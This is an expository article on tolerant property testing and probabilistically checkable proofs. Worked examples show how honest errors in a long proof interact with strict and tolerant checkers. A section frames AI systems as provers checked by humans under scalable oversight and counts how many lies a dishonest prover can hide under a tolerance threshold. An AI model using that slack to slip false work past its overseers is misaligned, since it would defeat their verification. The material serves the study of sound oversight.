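# Tolerant Property Testing and Sound Proof Checking When Honest Provers Make Mistakes

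## Checking long proofs by sampling, and what one honest mistake does

Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies randomized algorithms that read a small part of a large object and decide whether the whole object has some property. Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) apply the same idea to proofs. The author writes the proof in a special redundant format, and a checker reads a few randomly chosen places in it. Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* gives an example. A mathematician with a proof of several thousand pages, written in a formal language, could have a computer rewrite it without making it much longer. A colleague who then read 300 bits of the new version would accept an incorrect proof with probability only about 2^−100.

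Most of this theory assumes that an honest author gets every symbol right, so most of its guarantees don't cover an honest author who gets a few wrong. That case matters more now that researchers want to check the work of AI systems this way.

### Distance and testers

The relative Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the fraction of positions in which they differ. The strings 10110100 and 10010100 differ in one position out of eight, so their distance is 1/8. The distance of a string from a property is its distance from the nearest string that has the property. A string is ε-close to the property if that distance is at most ε, and ε-far otherwise.

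A tester is a randomized procedure that reads few positions of its input, accepts inputs that have the property and rejects inputs that are ε-far from it, with a small chance of error. *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* (Ron, 2025) gives the example of having a majority of 1s. If ε = 0.1, a string is far from this property when fewer than 40% of its bits are 1s, because more than a tenth of the bits would have to flip. A tester can read 400 random bits and accept if at least 45% of them are 1s. It errs at most about 2% of the time, and 400 bits are enough for a string of ten thousand bits or a billion.

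A string with 47% 1s lacks the property but is only 0.03 away from it, so the definition allows the tester to either accept or reject it. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) calls these inputs a "gray area". An honest proof with a few errors is also in this area.

### Codes that a few queries can test

Sampling is unlikely to catch an isolated error in an ordinary proof. If a proof has a million lines and one of them is false, a checker that reads 3,000 random lines finds the false one with probability 0.3%. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) explains that random checks can reveal errors if the proof's format is chosen carefully. The format comes from error-correcting codes.

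An error-correcting code turns each message into a longer string, its codeword, so that any two codewords differ in many positions. The smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ is the minimum distance d. A decoder can correct any e errors if and only if d ≥ 2e + 1 (Trevisan 2004, *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*). The simplest example repeats a bit three times. Its codewords are 000 and 111, so d is 3 and a decoder can correct one error, such as decoding 010 as 000.

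A locally testable code is a code with a tester that reads only a few positions. *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality* (Dinur, Evra and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the tester always accepts a codeword and rejects any other string with probability at least proportional to its distance from the code. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised the tester for the first known example, the Hadamard code. Each Hadamard codeword is the complete table of values of a linear function f, which satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all bit strings x and y, with addition modulo 2. The tester picks x and y at random, reads f(x), f(y) and f(x + y) from the table, and accepts if the equation holds.

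For two-bit inputs, the function that adds the bits mod 2 has the table 0, 1, 1, 0 for the inputs 00, 01, 10, 11. Changing the last entry to 1 gives a table at distance 1/4 from the nearest linear function. The equation fails for 6 of the 16 possible pairs (x, y), so the tester rejects with probability 3/8. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states the general theorem that a table which passes with probability at least 1 − ε is ε-close to linear. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) treats this as the general pattern in property testing, where testers work well when a global violation forces many local ones.

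The drawback of the Hadamard code is its length, since it encodes a k-bit message as a table of 2^k entries. Dinur and colleagues constructed the first codes that a tester can check with a constant number of queries, whose codewords are at most a constant factor longer than the message, and whose minimum distance is a constant fraction of the codeword length.

### PCPs, completeness and soundness

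In a PCP system a randomized checker, usually called the verifier, reads the whole claim but only a few positions of the alleged proof. The standard definition, which Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Locally Testable Codes and Proofs*, gives in full, has two conditions:

- Completeness: for every true claim there is a proof that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every false claim, and for every string that someone might offer as a proof, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2.

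The PCP theorem guarantees such a system for every claim in NP, the class of claims with short certificates that a computer can check quickly. The proofs have polynomial length, and the verifier reads only a constant number of positions.

Suppose a prover claims that some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula with three variables per clause. A naive checker would take the assignment, pick a clause at random and read the three relevant bits. But Arora points out that when the formula encodes a long computation, it is easy to satisfy all but a vanishing fraction of the clauses even if the claim is false, so this checker would almost never detect the error. A PCP verifier requires the assignment in encoded form. It checks that the string is close to some codeword, and then that the nearest codeword encodes a satisfying assignment.

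More generally, a system has completeness c and soundness s, where s < c, if the verifier accepts some proof of each true claim with probability at least c and accepts any proof of a false claim with probability at most s. Completeness is perfect when c = 1, which theorists prefer. Goldreich calls one reason for this preference "aesthetic", and adds that almost all known testers have perfect completeness anyway and that requiring it adds no overhead for linear codes.

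Perfect completeness is also useful in practice because a single failed test shows that something is wrong. The verifier can therefore repeat its test k times and reject at the first failure. The chance of accepting a false claim falls to s^k, while the chance of accepting a perfect proof of a true claim stays at 1. If c is below 1, the chance of accepting a true claim under this rule falls to c^k.

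Perfect completeness is not always available. *Imperfect Gaps in Gap-ETH and PCPs* (Bafna and Vyas, 2019) mentions the example of systems of linear equations with three variables each. An algorithm can quickly decide whether all the equations can hold at once, so a PCP whose tests are equations of this kind cannot have perfect completeness unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. Håstad's verifier, which reads three bits, accordingly has completeness slightly below 1. Even the best possible proof fails a few tests because of how the tests work, and any mistakes by the prover (the party that supplies the proof) are in addition to that.

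### A proof with a million entries

The standard definition doesn't cover the case where the claim is true and the prover is honest but some entries of the proof are wrong. Completeness guarantees only that some proof passes, and soundness applies only to false claims. Goldreich also gives a stronger definition, which known PCPs meet either as they are or with an easy modification. It requires the verifier to reject any string that is far from every valid proof, even when the claim is true, but it doesn't specify what the verifier should do with strings that are close to a valid proof.

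Suppose a proof has a million entries and the honest error rate, the fraction of entries that a prover trying to be correct gets wrong, is 0.1%, so a thousand entries are wrong. A strict checker runs 1,000 tests of three entries each and rejects if any test fails. Suppose also that the tests read all positions equally often, that the errors fall at random, and that a test fails whenever it reads a wrong entry. The last assumption is nearly exact for the linearity test, where one wrong entry out of three always breaks the equation. A single test then passes with probability 0.999³, or about 0.997. All 1,000 pass with probability 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the checker rejects the honest proof about 95% of the time.

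Running fewer tests makes both honest and dishonest provers more likely to pass. The table compares the honest proof with a false claim's proof, which fails 1% of the tests.

| Number of tests | Strict checker rejects the honest proof | Strict checker accepts the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 90% |
| 100 | 26% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.004% |

No row is satisfactory. With 1,000 tests, the strict checker would accept the honest proof nine times out of ten only if about 35 or fewer of the proof's million entries were wrong.

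These errors are slips in the entries of the finished proof. A mistake that the prover makes earlier, in the argument itself, can do more harm than a thousand scattered slips, because the encoding is designed to spread it. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so one wrong bit in a message changes half of its Hadamard codeword. If a prover faithfully encodes a flawed argument, the result is far from every valid proof, and a verifier of Goldreich's stronger kind will probably reject it, even if the claim is true.

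A checker that attributed failed tests to honest error and accepted anyway would accept every string, even one consisting entirely of zeros, so it would accept a false claim with probability 1. Milder versions of this policy have the same defect. A checker that discards each failed test and draws a new one until 1,000 have passed will almost never reject a proof. A checker that lets the prover correct an entry whenever a test fails gives a dishonest prover the same opportunity, and the soundness guarantee holds only if the proof stays fixed while the checker chooses where to look. The checker also can't distinguish honest mistakes from lies, the wrong entries that a prover has chosen in order to get a false claim accepted, because a test can reveal only that an entry is wrong.

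The number of failures gives some evidence of which proof is false. With the figures above, the honest proof fails about 3 of the 1,000 tests and the false one about 10. Neither the strict checker nor the checker that ignores failures uses that difference.

### AI systems as provers

The question has become practical through research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people lack the time or resources to check in full. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) models a powerful AI system as the prover and a human or weaker model as the verifier. Completeness then means that a truthful system can get a correct output accepted, and soundness means that no system, however it behaves, is likely to get a wrong one accepted.

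Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a language model that learns to write legal contracts. Human judgment determines whether each passage is correct, but having an expert read a whole contract for each training label would cost too much. They treat the expert as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings the checker cannot inspect, and look for protocols that consult it rarely.

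Both the model and the human oracle make mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) measured how often language models get a single step wrong in a disk-moving puzzle. The error rate differed between models, but each model's rate stayed nearly constant as the number of disks grew, so the expected number of errors rises in proportion to the length of the task. A model that errs on 0.1% of steps, with nothing to catch its errors, has practically no chance of completing a million steps without one. Chen and colleagues describe human judgment, which serves as the oracle, as "already error-prone". If the checker's verdict is also used as a training signal, a strict checker would penalize a truthful model nearly as often as a lying one.

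Researchers have developed three responses:

- Accept proofs that are nearly valid, an approach called tolerant testing, which Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld were the first to define explicitly and which Ron surveys.
- Repair the errors so that the checker can stay strict, as Fürer and colleagues did in 1989 for interactive proofs by adding a round (a method that *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) reuses) and as Bafna and Vyas did for PCPs.
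- Admit only arguments whose conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the supporting answers are wrong, which is the condition that Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues impose under the name of robustness, while *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* asks for conclusions that also withstand human answers that are wrong in a systematic way.

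## Tests that accept nearly valid inputs

In *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (2004; journal version 2006), Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld extended a tester's guarantee of acceptance from valid inputs to inputs with a few wrong entries. A tolerant tester has two thresholds, ε1 and ε2, where 0 ≤ ε1 < ε2 ≤ 1. With probability at least 2/3, it accepts any input that is ε1-close to the property and rejects any input that is ε2-far from it. It may give either answer on inputs in between. An ordinary tester has ε1 = 0.

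A proof with a thousand wrong entries out of a million is at distance at most 0.001 from a valid one. A tolerant tester with ε1 = 0.001 and ε2 = 0.01 must accept it, and must reject any proof of the same length that needs more than ten thousand entries changed to become valid.

The figure 2/3 is a convention. Running the tester repeatedly and taking the majority answer lowers the chance of error to any γ, and Ron notes that the number of runs grows only with log(1/γ). But Goldreich (2016), *Ramifications and related topics*, shows that a tolerant tester that always accepts ε1-close inputs must read more than ε1·n of an input's n positions. Suppose such a tester reads q positions and rejects an ε2-far input in some run. Copying the q entries it read in that run into a valid input produces a hybrid, which the tester also rejects when it makes the same random choices. The hybrid therefore can't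 be ε1-close. But it differs from a valid input in at most q positions, so q must be larger than ε1·n. With ε1 = 0.001, the tester needs more than a thousand queries for a million entries and more than a million queries for a billion. A tolerant checker that makes few queries therefore can't have perfect completeness, and it can't follow the rule of rejecting at the first failed test.

### Estimating the distance

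Parnas and colleagues also defined distance approximation, in which the algorithm estimates how far the input is from the property. In the simplest version, the estimate is within δ of the true distance d with probability at least 2/3. *Erasure-Resilient Property Testing* (Dixit, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal definition of a looser version that also allows a multiplicative factor η ≥ 1, so the estimate lies between d/η − δ and d. Without δ, the algorithm would have to distinguish a perfect input from one with a single wrong entry, which usually requires reading almost the whole input. Researchers therefore keep δ or assume that the distance exceeds some minimum.

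Tolerant testing and distance approximation are essentially the same task, and Ron gives the argument in both directions. A distance estimator becomes a tolerant tester for ε1 and ε2 if we run it with additive error δ = (ε2 − ε1)/2 and accept when the estimate is at most ε1 + δ. For an ε1-close input, a correct estimate is at most ε1 + δ, so the tester accepts. For an ε2-far input, a correct estimate is more than ε2 − δ = ε1 + δ, so the tester rejects.

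Going from a tolerant tester to an estimator takes a search. At the start the distance could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The search runs the tester with ε1 and ε2 set one third and two thirds of the way along the current interval. If the tester accepts, the distance is at most ε2 and the search drops the top third. If the tester rejects, the distance is more than ε1 and the search drops the bottom third. It stops when the interval is no longer than 2δ and returns the midpoint. Here is a search with true distance 0.3 and δ = 0.1:

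| Step | Interval | ε1 | ε2 | Answer | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | accept | 0 to 0.667 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.444 | reject | 0.222 to 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.222 to 0.667 | 0.370 | 0.519 | accept | 0.222 to 0.519 |
| 4 | 0.222 to 0.519 | 0.321 | 0.420 | accept | 0.222 to 0.420 |

The last interval is 0.198 long, and its midpoint, 0.321, is within 0.1 of the true distance of 0.3. In step 2 the distance lies between the two thresholds, so the tester could also have accepted. The search would then have kept the interval from 0 to 0.444, which also contains 0.3. The search drops a third of the interval each time, instead of half as in an ordinary binary search, so that either answer is safe when the distance lies between the thresholds.

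If each answer were right with probability 2/3, all four would be right only about 20% of the time. The search therefore repeats the tester within each step and takes the majority answer. The number of steps grows slowly as δ shrinks (ten for δ = 0.01). In *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions*, Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Waingarten (2019) report that converting in either direction multiplies the number of queries by at most a logarithmic factor. The search needs a tester that works for every pair ε1 < ε2. If the tester works only when ε2 is more than twice ε1, a similar search gives an estimate that can be off by a factor of about two.

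### The tolerance that ordinary testers already have

Some ordinary testers are slightly tolerant without any change. Suppose a tester makes q queries, each equally likely to fall on any position, though the queries may depend on one another, as x, y and x + y do in the linearity test. If the input is at distance ε′ from the property, each query has probability ε′ of landing where the input differs from the nearest valid input, so the probability that any query does is at most qε′. If none does, the tester reads exactly what it would have read in the valid input, which it accepts with probability at least 2/3. Goldreich concludes that the tester accepts the nearly valid input with probability at least 2/3 − qε′.

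For ε′ = 1/(10q) that probability is about 0.57, while an ε-far input passes with probability at most 0.33. To separate the two cases as reliably as before, one can repeat the tester a fixed number of times and accept if more than, say, 45% of the runs accept. This gives a tolerant tester with ε1 = 1/(10q) that makes only a constant factor more queries.

Each additional query reduces tolerance because it may hit a wrong entry. A tester needs on the order of 1/ε queries to detect that an input is ε-far, so ε1 can be at most a constant fraction of ε. The linearity test achieves tolerance of that order. Smooth verifiers, which are PCP verifiers that query all positions equally often, have weak tolerance for the same reason.

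Some testers have a built-in tolerance far below the distance at which they reject. A function of n bits with values 0 and 1 is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the value from 1 to 0. The best known tester for this property, by Khot, Minzer and Safra, makes about √n/ε² queries, spread roughly evenly over the possible inputs, so its built-in tolerance is only about ε²/√n. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, it rejects functions at distance 0.1 but is guaranteed to accept only those within 0.001. With ε = 0.01, the ratio between the two thresholds grows from 100 to 1,000. Pallavoor and colleagues designed an algorithm that keeps this ratio at about √n, up to logarithmic factors, however small the distance.

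### Why counting failed tests can mislead

One way to get more tolerance is to run many tests and accept if few fail. Whether this works depends on which parts of the input the tests read. Ron shows the problem with arrays of numbers, where the property is again monotonicity, which here means that the entries never decrease from left to right.

The first tester for this property, by Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, picks about 2/ε random positions and looks up the value at each one by binary search. Each search compares the value with the middle entry, moves to the left half if the value is smaller or the right half if it is larger, and repeats. The tester rejects if any search doesn't end at the position its value came from. Every search succeeds in a sorted array with distinct values, but in an ε-far array the searches fail for at least an ε-fraction of the positions.

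The fraction of failed searches is therefore never below the distance, but it can be far above it. Compare two arrays of eight entries:

- [2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7] consists of swapped pairs. Four of the eight searches fail, and four entries have to change, one in each pair. The distance is 1/2.
- [1, 2, 3, 8, 4, 5, 6, 7] has one misplaced large value. Every search starts by reading the 8 in the fourth position, so the searches for 4, 5, 6 and 7 all turn left and fail. Changing the 8 to a 4 repairs the array, so the distance is 1/8.

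Both arrays fail half of the searches at any length n, but the first has distance 1/2 and the second has distance 1/n. With a million entries, an array that fails half of the searches could have 500,000 errors or one. The weak-tolerance argument doesn't help here, because binary search reads some positions much more often than others, and an error in the middle affects every search that should go right. An honest author who made one mistake in a heavily used position would look the same as one who got half the entries wrong.

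Comparing entries in a small random sample can produce the opposite error and underestimate the distance. If a checker reads 100 random entries from a million-entry array of swapped pairs, it has about a 0.5% chance of reading both members of at least one pair. Otherwise, the sample is sorted, and the checker would estimate the distance as 0 when it is 1/2.

### Counting errors through the violation graph

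The algorithm of Parnas and colleagues avoids both mistakes by estimating how many entries are in conflict and how the conflicts overlap. The violation graph of an array has a vertex for each position and an edge between two positions whenever their entries are in the wrong order. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The distance to monotonicity equals the size of the smallest vertex cover divided by n.

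Any repair of the array must change at least one entry in each wrongly ordered pair, so the changed positions form a vertex cover. Conversely, any vertex cover gives a repair. The entries outside the cover are already in order, and giving each entry in the cover the value of the nearest uncovered entry to its left (or to its right, if there is none on the left) makes the array monotone. For the swapped pairs, the graph has four separate edges, so the smallest cover has four vertices. For the misplaced 8, the graph is a star with the 8 at the centre, and that vertex alone covers all four edges.

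Computing the smallest cover would require reading the whole array, so the algorithm estimates the size of a matching instead. A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices, and it is maximal if no other edge can be added to it. Let M be the number of edges in a maximal matching. Every vertex cover contains at least one endpoint of each of these edges, so it has at least M vertices. The 2M endpoints form a cover, because any edge that touched none of them could be added to the matching. The number of entries that have to change is therefore between M and 2M.

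An algorithm can use the median to estimate M by sampling. Suppose the values are distinct and the algorithm knows the median. Then the left half of the array has as many entries above the median as the right half has at or below it. Each of these entries on the left is out of order with each of those on the right, so they can all be paired off. The algorithm estimates the number of these pairs by sampling the left half. Once these entries are removed, no out-of-order pair has one member in each half, so the algorithm can treat the two halves separately in the same way.

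In [1, 2, 3, 8, 4, 5, 6, 7] the median is 4. The left half has one value greater than 4, the 8, and the right half has one value that is at most 4, the 4 itself. Once these two are matched, the remaining values are in order, so M = 1. In the array of swapped pairs, the algorithm finds no pairs to match in the first two rounds and all four in the third. Following every branch of this recursion would take too long for a large array, so the algorithm samples random paths through an approximate version of the recursion tree.

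The guarantee has ε2 = 2ε1 + δ because of the gap between M and 2M. If the array is ε1-close to monotone, then M/n is at most ε1. If it is farther than 2ε1 + δ from monotone, then M/n is more than ε1 + δ/2. An estimate of M/n with error less than δ/4 separates the two cases. With ε1 = δ = 1%, the tester accepts arrays in which at most 1% of the entries have to change and rejects those in which more than 3% do.

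### Faster and more accurate estimates

Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating the Distance to a Monotone Function*, report that the original algorithm makes about (log n)^7/δ^4 queries. This grows very slowly with n, but for a million entries (log n)^7 is more than a billion, so reading the whole array would take fewer queries. Their own algorithm takes time proportional to log n divided by the distance, apart from a very slowly growing factor. For a million entries at distance 0.01, that is a few thousand steps, ignoring constants.

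The improvement comes from a better way of deciding which positions look wrong. A position is "big" if it is at one end of some interval in which about half or more of the entries are in the wrong order relative to it. Ailon and colleagues proved that the fraction of big positions is between the distance and slightly more than twice the distance. In the array with the misplaced 8, only the 8 and the 4 next to it are big, although four searches fail. The algorithm picks random positions and samples a few entries from intervals of increasing length on either side of each. It tries smaller and smaller thresholds until it finds one that the array's distance exceeds.

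Both earlier algorithms can still overestimate the distance by a factor of two. In an array of swapped pairs, every position is big because its partner makes up half of a two-entry interval. Saks and Seshadhri (2013) point out in *Estimating the longest increasing sequence in polylogarithmic time* that both algorithms can return n for this array, although only n/2 entries have to change. They removed the factor of two by estimating the distance to within a factor of 1 + τ for any τ > 0, or to within any additive error δ.

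The idea can be explained with a game between a prover and a verifier. The prover claims that at least a fraction b of an array's entries already form an increasing sequence. In each round, the verifier secretly picks a random entry, and the prover names an entry at which to split the array. If the two entries are in the wrong order, the prover loses the round. Otherwise the verifier says which side of the split its entry is on, and they repeat the process on that side until only the verifier's entry is left, in which case the prover wins. An honest prover always splits at a member of the longest increasing sequence, so it wins exactly when the verifier has picked a member of that sequence, and no other strategy wins more often. The verifier plays many rounds and accepts the claim if the prover wins at least a fraction b − δ/2 of them.

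In this game, counting failures measures the distance. With the misplaced 8, an honest prover never splits at the 8, so only one of the eight possible choices makes a round fail, compared with four for binary search. The actual algorithm has no prover, so it has to find good splitting points by sampling. This is difficult because the right choice in one part of the array can depend on fine details in a distant part. The algorithm's running time is a power of log n multiplied by (1/δ)^O(1/δ). With δ = 0.1, the second factor is 10 raised to some multiple of 10.

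Distance from being sorted is much easier to estimate for arrays that contain only 0s and 1s. Raskhodnikova, in *Sublinear Algorithms*, presents an algorithm that reads a random sample and returns the sample's exact distance from being sorted as its estimate. It takes time proportional to 1/δ², whatever the length of the array. For such arrays the largest matching and the smallest vertex cover have the same size, so the factor of two does not arise. Repeatedly deleting a 1 and the 0 directly after it finds the matching. Deleting two such pairs from 100101 leaves 01, so two of its six entries have to change.

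### Tolerant testers from learning algorithms

Machine learning theory offers a more general method than the specialized algorithm for monotone arrays. An agnostic learner for a class of functions receives labelled examples of a function that may not belong to the class. It outputs a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above the smallest error of any function in the class. The learner is proper if its hypothesis always belongs to the class.

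*Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (Eden, Glinskih and Raskhodnikova, 2025) uses the fact that a proper agnostic learner yields a distance estimator. The estimator runs the learner on a function f to get a hypothesis h, then compares h with f at about 1/ε² random points. Since h belongs to the class, the fraction of all points where it disagrees with f is at least the distance from f to the class, and the learner guarantees that this fraction exceeds the distance by at most ε. The argument fails for an improper learner, which might output a near copy of f even when f is far from the class, making the estimate close to zero.

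For a black-and-white image, Eden and colleagues can estimate the distance to the nearest triangle in time about 1/ε^6, and to the nearest convex shape in about 1/ε^5, up to logarithmic factors. The method also finds a valid object that is almost the nearest, which is more than a tester needs and can make the method slow.

Carenini and Seth (2026) proved in *Testing Implies Distance Estimation with Polynomial Loss* that any tester for a graph property can be turned into a distance estimator without a learner, using only polynomially more queries, when distance is the fraction of vertex pairs that have to change. This guarantee does not extend to properties of strings.

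## How many lies fit under a tolerance threshold

A tolerant tester accepts an honest proof with a few wrong entries, so it must also accept a dishonest proof with equally few. Its upper threshold, ε2, limits how many lies can get through.

Suppose a tester accepts every ε2-far input with probability at most β. If it accepts a prover's string with probability greater than β, the string isn't ε2-far, so some valid input differs from it in at most ε2·n positions. *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz and Minton, 2010) states the soundness of a related test in this contrapositive form. If we count each entry that differs from the nearest valid input as a lie, the string contains at most ε2·n lies.

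For proofs with n = 1,000,000 entries, a tester with ε1 = 1% and ε2 = 4% must accept an honest proof with up to 10,000 wrong entries. Any proof it accepts with probability greater than β has at most 40,000 wrong entries.

A liar who makes no honest mistakes can use all 40,000 wrong entries for lies. Subtracting the 10,000 honest errors, which leaves room for 30,000 lies, is correct only if the liar makes that many honest mistakes too. The gap ε2 − ε1, here 30,000 entries, is how many more wrong entries the liar can have than an honest prover who uses the full 1%.

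The tester has to accept every ε1-close input, whoever wrote it, so a liar can always get at least 10,000 lies through. Whether an input with between 10,000 and 40,000 lies passes depends on the tester. A better tester can bring ε2 down towards ε1, but no tolerant tester can bring the number of lies that can get through below ε1·n.

The probability β applies to a single check of one proof. If β = 1/3 and the prover may resubmit, a proof full of lies could get through after three attempts on average. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes β smaller, but the 10,000 lies still pass because they fit under the tolerance threshold.

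### The failure rate of the linearity test

The linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) at random x and y. It shows how close ε2 can get to ε1. Let δ be the distance from f to the nearest linear function, and let r be the probability that one test fails. A checker can estimate r by running many tests, but the number of lies depends on δ, so the checker also needs a relation between r and δ.

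The upper bound, r ≤ 3δ, follows from the argument used to show that ordinary testers are slightly tolerant. A test can fail only if at least one of its three reads hits an entry where f differs from the nearest linear function, and each read does so with probability δ.

The lower bound is harder, because a table that is far from linear might conceivably pass almost every test. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, ruled this out by proving r ≥ δ with Fourier analysis, which here means comparing f with every linear function at once:

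1. Write 1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1. Addition modulo 2 becomes multiplication, and a test passes exactly when the product of its three values is 1. The product is −1 when the test fails, so its average is 1 − 2r.
2. For each linear function, let c be the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the fraction on which f disagrees. A linear function at distance d from f has c = 1 − 2d, so the largest c is 1 − 2δ.
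3. Any two linear functions agree on exactly half of the inputs, which makes them perpendicular when we treat them as vectors. It follows that f is the sum of all the linear functions, each multiplied by its own c, and that the squares of the c's add up to 1.
4. Substitute this sum for f in all three factors of the product. Every term that mixes different linear functions averages to zero, and what remains is the sum of the cubes of the c's. Raskhodnikova calls this the sum-of-cubes lemma.
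5. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c times the sum of the squares, which is 1 − 2δ. So 1 − 2r ≤ 1 − 2δ, and r ≥ δ.

We can check the formula on the table 0, 1, 1, 1, which is the table for adding two bits with its last entry wrong. There are four linear functions of two bits: the constant 0, the first bit, the second bit and their sum. The table agrees with the constant on one input out of four and with each of the others on three, so the c's are −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Their squares add up to 1 and their cubes to 1/4, so r = (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8, which matches the earlier result from counting pairs.

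For small δ there is a much better bound, r ≥ 3δ − 6δ². Bellare and colleagues credit it to an earlier paper by Bellare, Goldwasser, Lund and Russell, and they refine it into an exact formula. A test fails when one of its reads hits a wrong entry or when all three do. If exactly two do, the errors cancel. Any two of the points x, y and x + y are independent, so any given pair of reads both hit wrong entries with probability δ². Let s be the probability that all three do. Then exactly one read hits a wrong entry with probability 3δ − 6δ² + 3s, and adding the case of three wrong reads gives

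r = 3δ − 6δ² + 4s.

Since s can't be negative, r is at least 3δ − 6δ². In the two-bit example, s is 0 and δ is 1/4, and the formula gives 3/8 again.

A liar who wants as few failures as possible needs s = 0, and can get it by putting all the lies at inputs that start with 1. No test can then hit three lies, because when x and y both start with 1, x + y starts with 0. The bound therefore can't be improved for small δ, and a more elaborate arrangement by Bellare and colleagues shows that it is exact up to δ = 5/16. For δ above 45/128, or about 0.35, r ≥ δ is the better bound. *Breaking the ε-Soundness Bound of the Linearity Test over GF(2)*, by Kaufman, Litsyn and Xie, shows that r ≥ δ is not quite exact there, but improves it by only about 0.0000001 at δ = 0.4.

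### What a 4% threshold lets through

Suppose an honest prover gets 1% of the entries wrong. Its failure rate r is at most 3%, so a checker might accept whenever at most 4% of the tests fail, to leave some room for chance. Assume for now that the checker runs enough tests to measure r exactly. The number of lies it can rule out depends on which lower bound it uses.

| Lower bound on r | Largest δ when r is 4% | Wrong entries per million |
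|---|---|---|
| 2δ/9 | 18% | 180,000 |
| δ/2 | 8% | 80,000 |
| δ | 4% | 40,000 |
| 3δ − 6δ², together with r ≥ δ | 1.37% | 13,700 |

The first row is the original analysis by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. The second comes from the proof that Moshkovitz and Minton give, which holds for r < 2/9. The last row is the smaller solution of 3δ − 6δ² = 0.04, which is δ = (3 − √8.04)/12, or about 0.0137. There is a second solution near 0.486 because 3δ − 6δ² falls again once δ passes 1/4, and the bound r ≥ δ is needed to exclude it.

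All four rows describe the same test with the same results. A liar could never have hidden more than about 13,700 wrong entries under this threshold, but the weaker analyses give looser bounds. This limit is still about 3,700 above the honest prover's 10,000 wrong entries, and a careful liar can make all 13,700 errors deliberate.

The checker has to estimate r from a sample. Suppose it must distinguish an honest failure rate of 3% from a rate of 5%, with the threshold at 4%. With m tests, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/m), which for r = 5% is 0.218/√m. To accept a table with r = 5% only 1% of the time, the threshold has to be about 2.33 standard deviations below 5%. So m must be about (2.33 × 0.218/0.01)², or roughly 2,600.

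The checker runs 2,600 tests and accepts if at most 104 fail. If an honest table has a 3% failure rate, the checker rejects it about 0.2% of the time. The checker makes 7,800 reads regardless of the table's length.

With the sharper bound, every table at distance 1.73% or more fails at least 5% of the tests. The checker is therefore a tolerant tester with ε1 = 1%, ε2 = 1.73% and β of about 1%, and this guarantee allows up to 17,300 lies per million entries. The bound r ≥ δ alone would give only ε2 = 5%.

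More tests can reduce the room for lies further. Bellare and colleagues also found the largest possible value of r for each distance. At δ = 1%, the failure rate is between 2.94% and 2.97% however the errors are arranged, so it almost determines the distance, unlike in the binary-search test for sorted arrays. About 100,000 tests can separate δ = 1% from δ = 1.1%, by the same kind of calculation as before. That takes 300,000 reads, which makes sense only if the table is much longer than a million entries, and it still leaves room for 11,000 lies per million entries. The checker can get below 10,000 only by lowering ε1, which requires the honest prover to make fewer mistakes.

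These numbers are for tables of bits. A low failure rate can be more misleading when the entries come from a larger set. Moshkovitz and Minton describe an example that Bellare and colleagues attribute to Coppersmith. Each input is a list of numbers modulo 9, and its entry in the table is the first number in the list, rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. The table is at distance 2/3 from linear but fails only 2/9 of the tests, so a checker that tolerated a 25% failure rate would accept it with two thirds of its entries wrong. A 4% threshold is safe, because δ is at most 2r whenever the failure rate r is below 2/9.

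### What the surviving lies can change

The harm that 13,700 or 40,000 lies can do depends on how the checker uses the entries. Suppose the entries are a million unencoded yes-or-no answers, and the conclusion is whether the number of yes answers is odd. A single lie reverses that conclusion. O'Donnell (2021) calls an answer pivotal if changing it alone changes the result, and for this function, parity, every answer is pivotal on every input.

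An ordinary proof is valid only if every step is, so its validity is the AND of its steps. If 999,999 steps are correct and one is false, misreporting that one step makes the whole proof look valid. O'Donnell's average measure of sensitivity is a poor guide to what a liar can do here, because it averages over random answers and a proof's steps aren't random. By that measure, AND is one of the least sensitive functions, since each of n random answers is pivotal with probability only 2^(1−n).

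A majority vote is more robust. If 55% of the million answers are yes, 40,000 lies leave 510,000 yes answers and the outcome doesn't change. If only 53% are yes, the same number of lies leaves 490,000 and reverses the outcome.

An error-correcting code can protect even a parity. Suppose the prover must submit its answers as a codeword, and the code's minimum distance, as a fraction of its length, is more than 2·ε2. No string can be within ε2 of two codewords, because those codewords would then differ in at most a 2·ε2 fraction of positions. An accepted string therefore has exactly one codeword within ε2 and decodes to one message. With ε2 = 4% and a million entries, any two codewords differ in more than 80,000 positions. A liar can still submit up to 40,000 wrong entries, but the decoder corrects them and the message stays the same.

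In *Tolerant Locally Testable Codes*, Guruswami and Rudra argue for tolerant testers because codes are meant to correct a few errors, and a tester that rejects a string the decoder could have corrected defeats that purpose. They would use the tester as a filter, running the computationally intensive decoder only on strings that the tester accepts.

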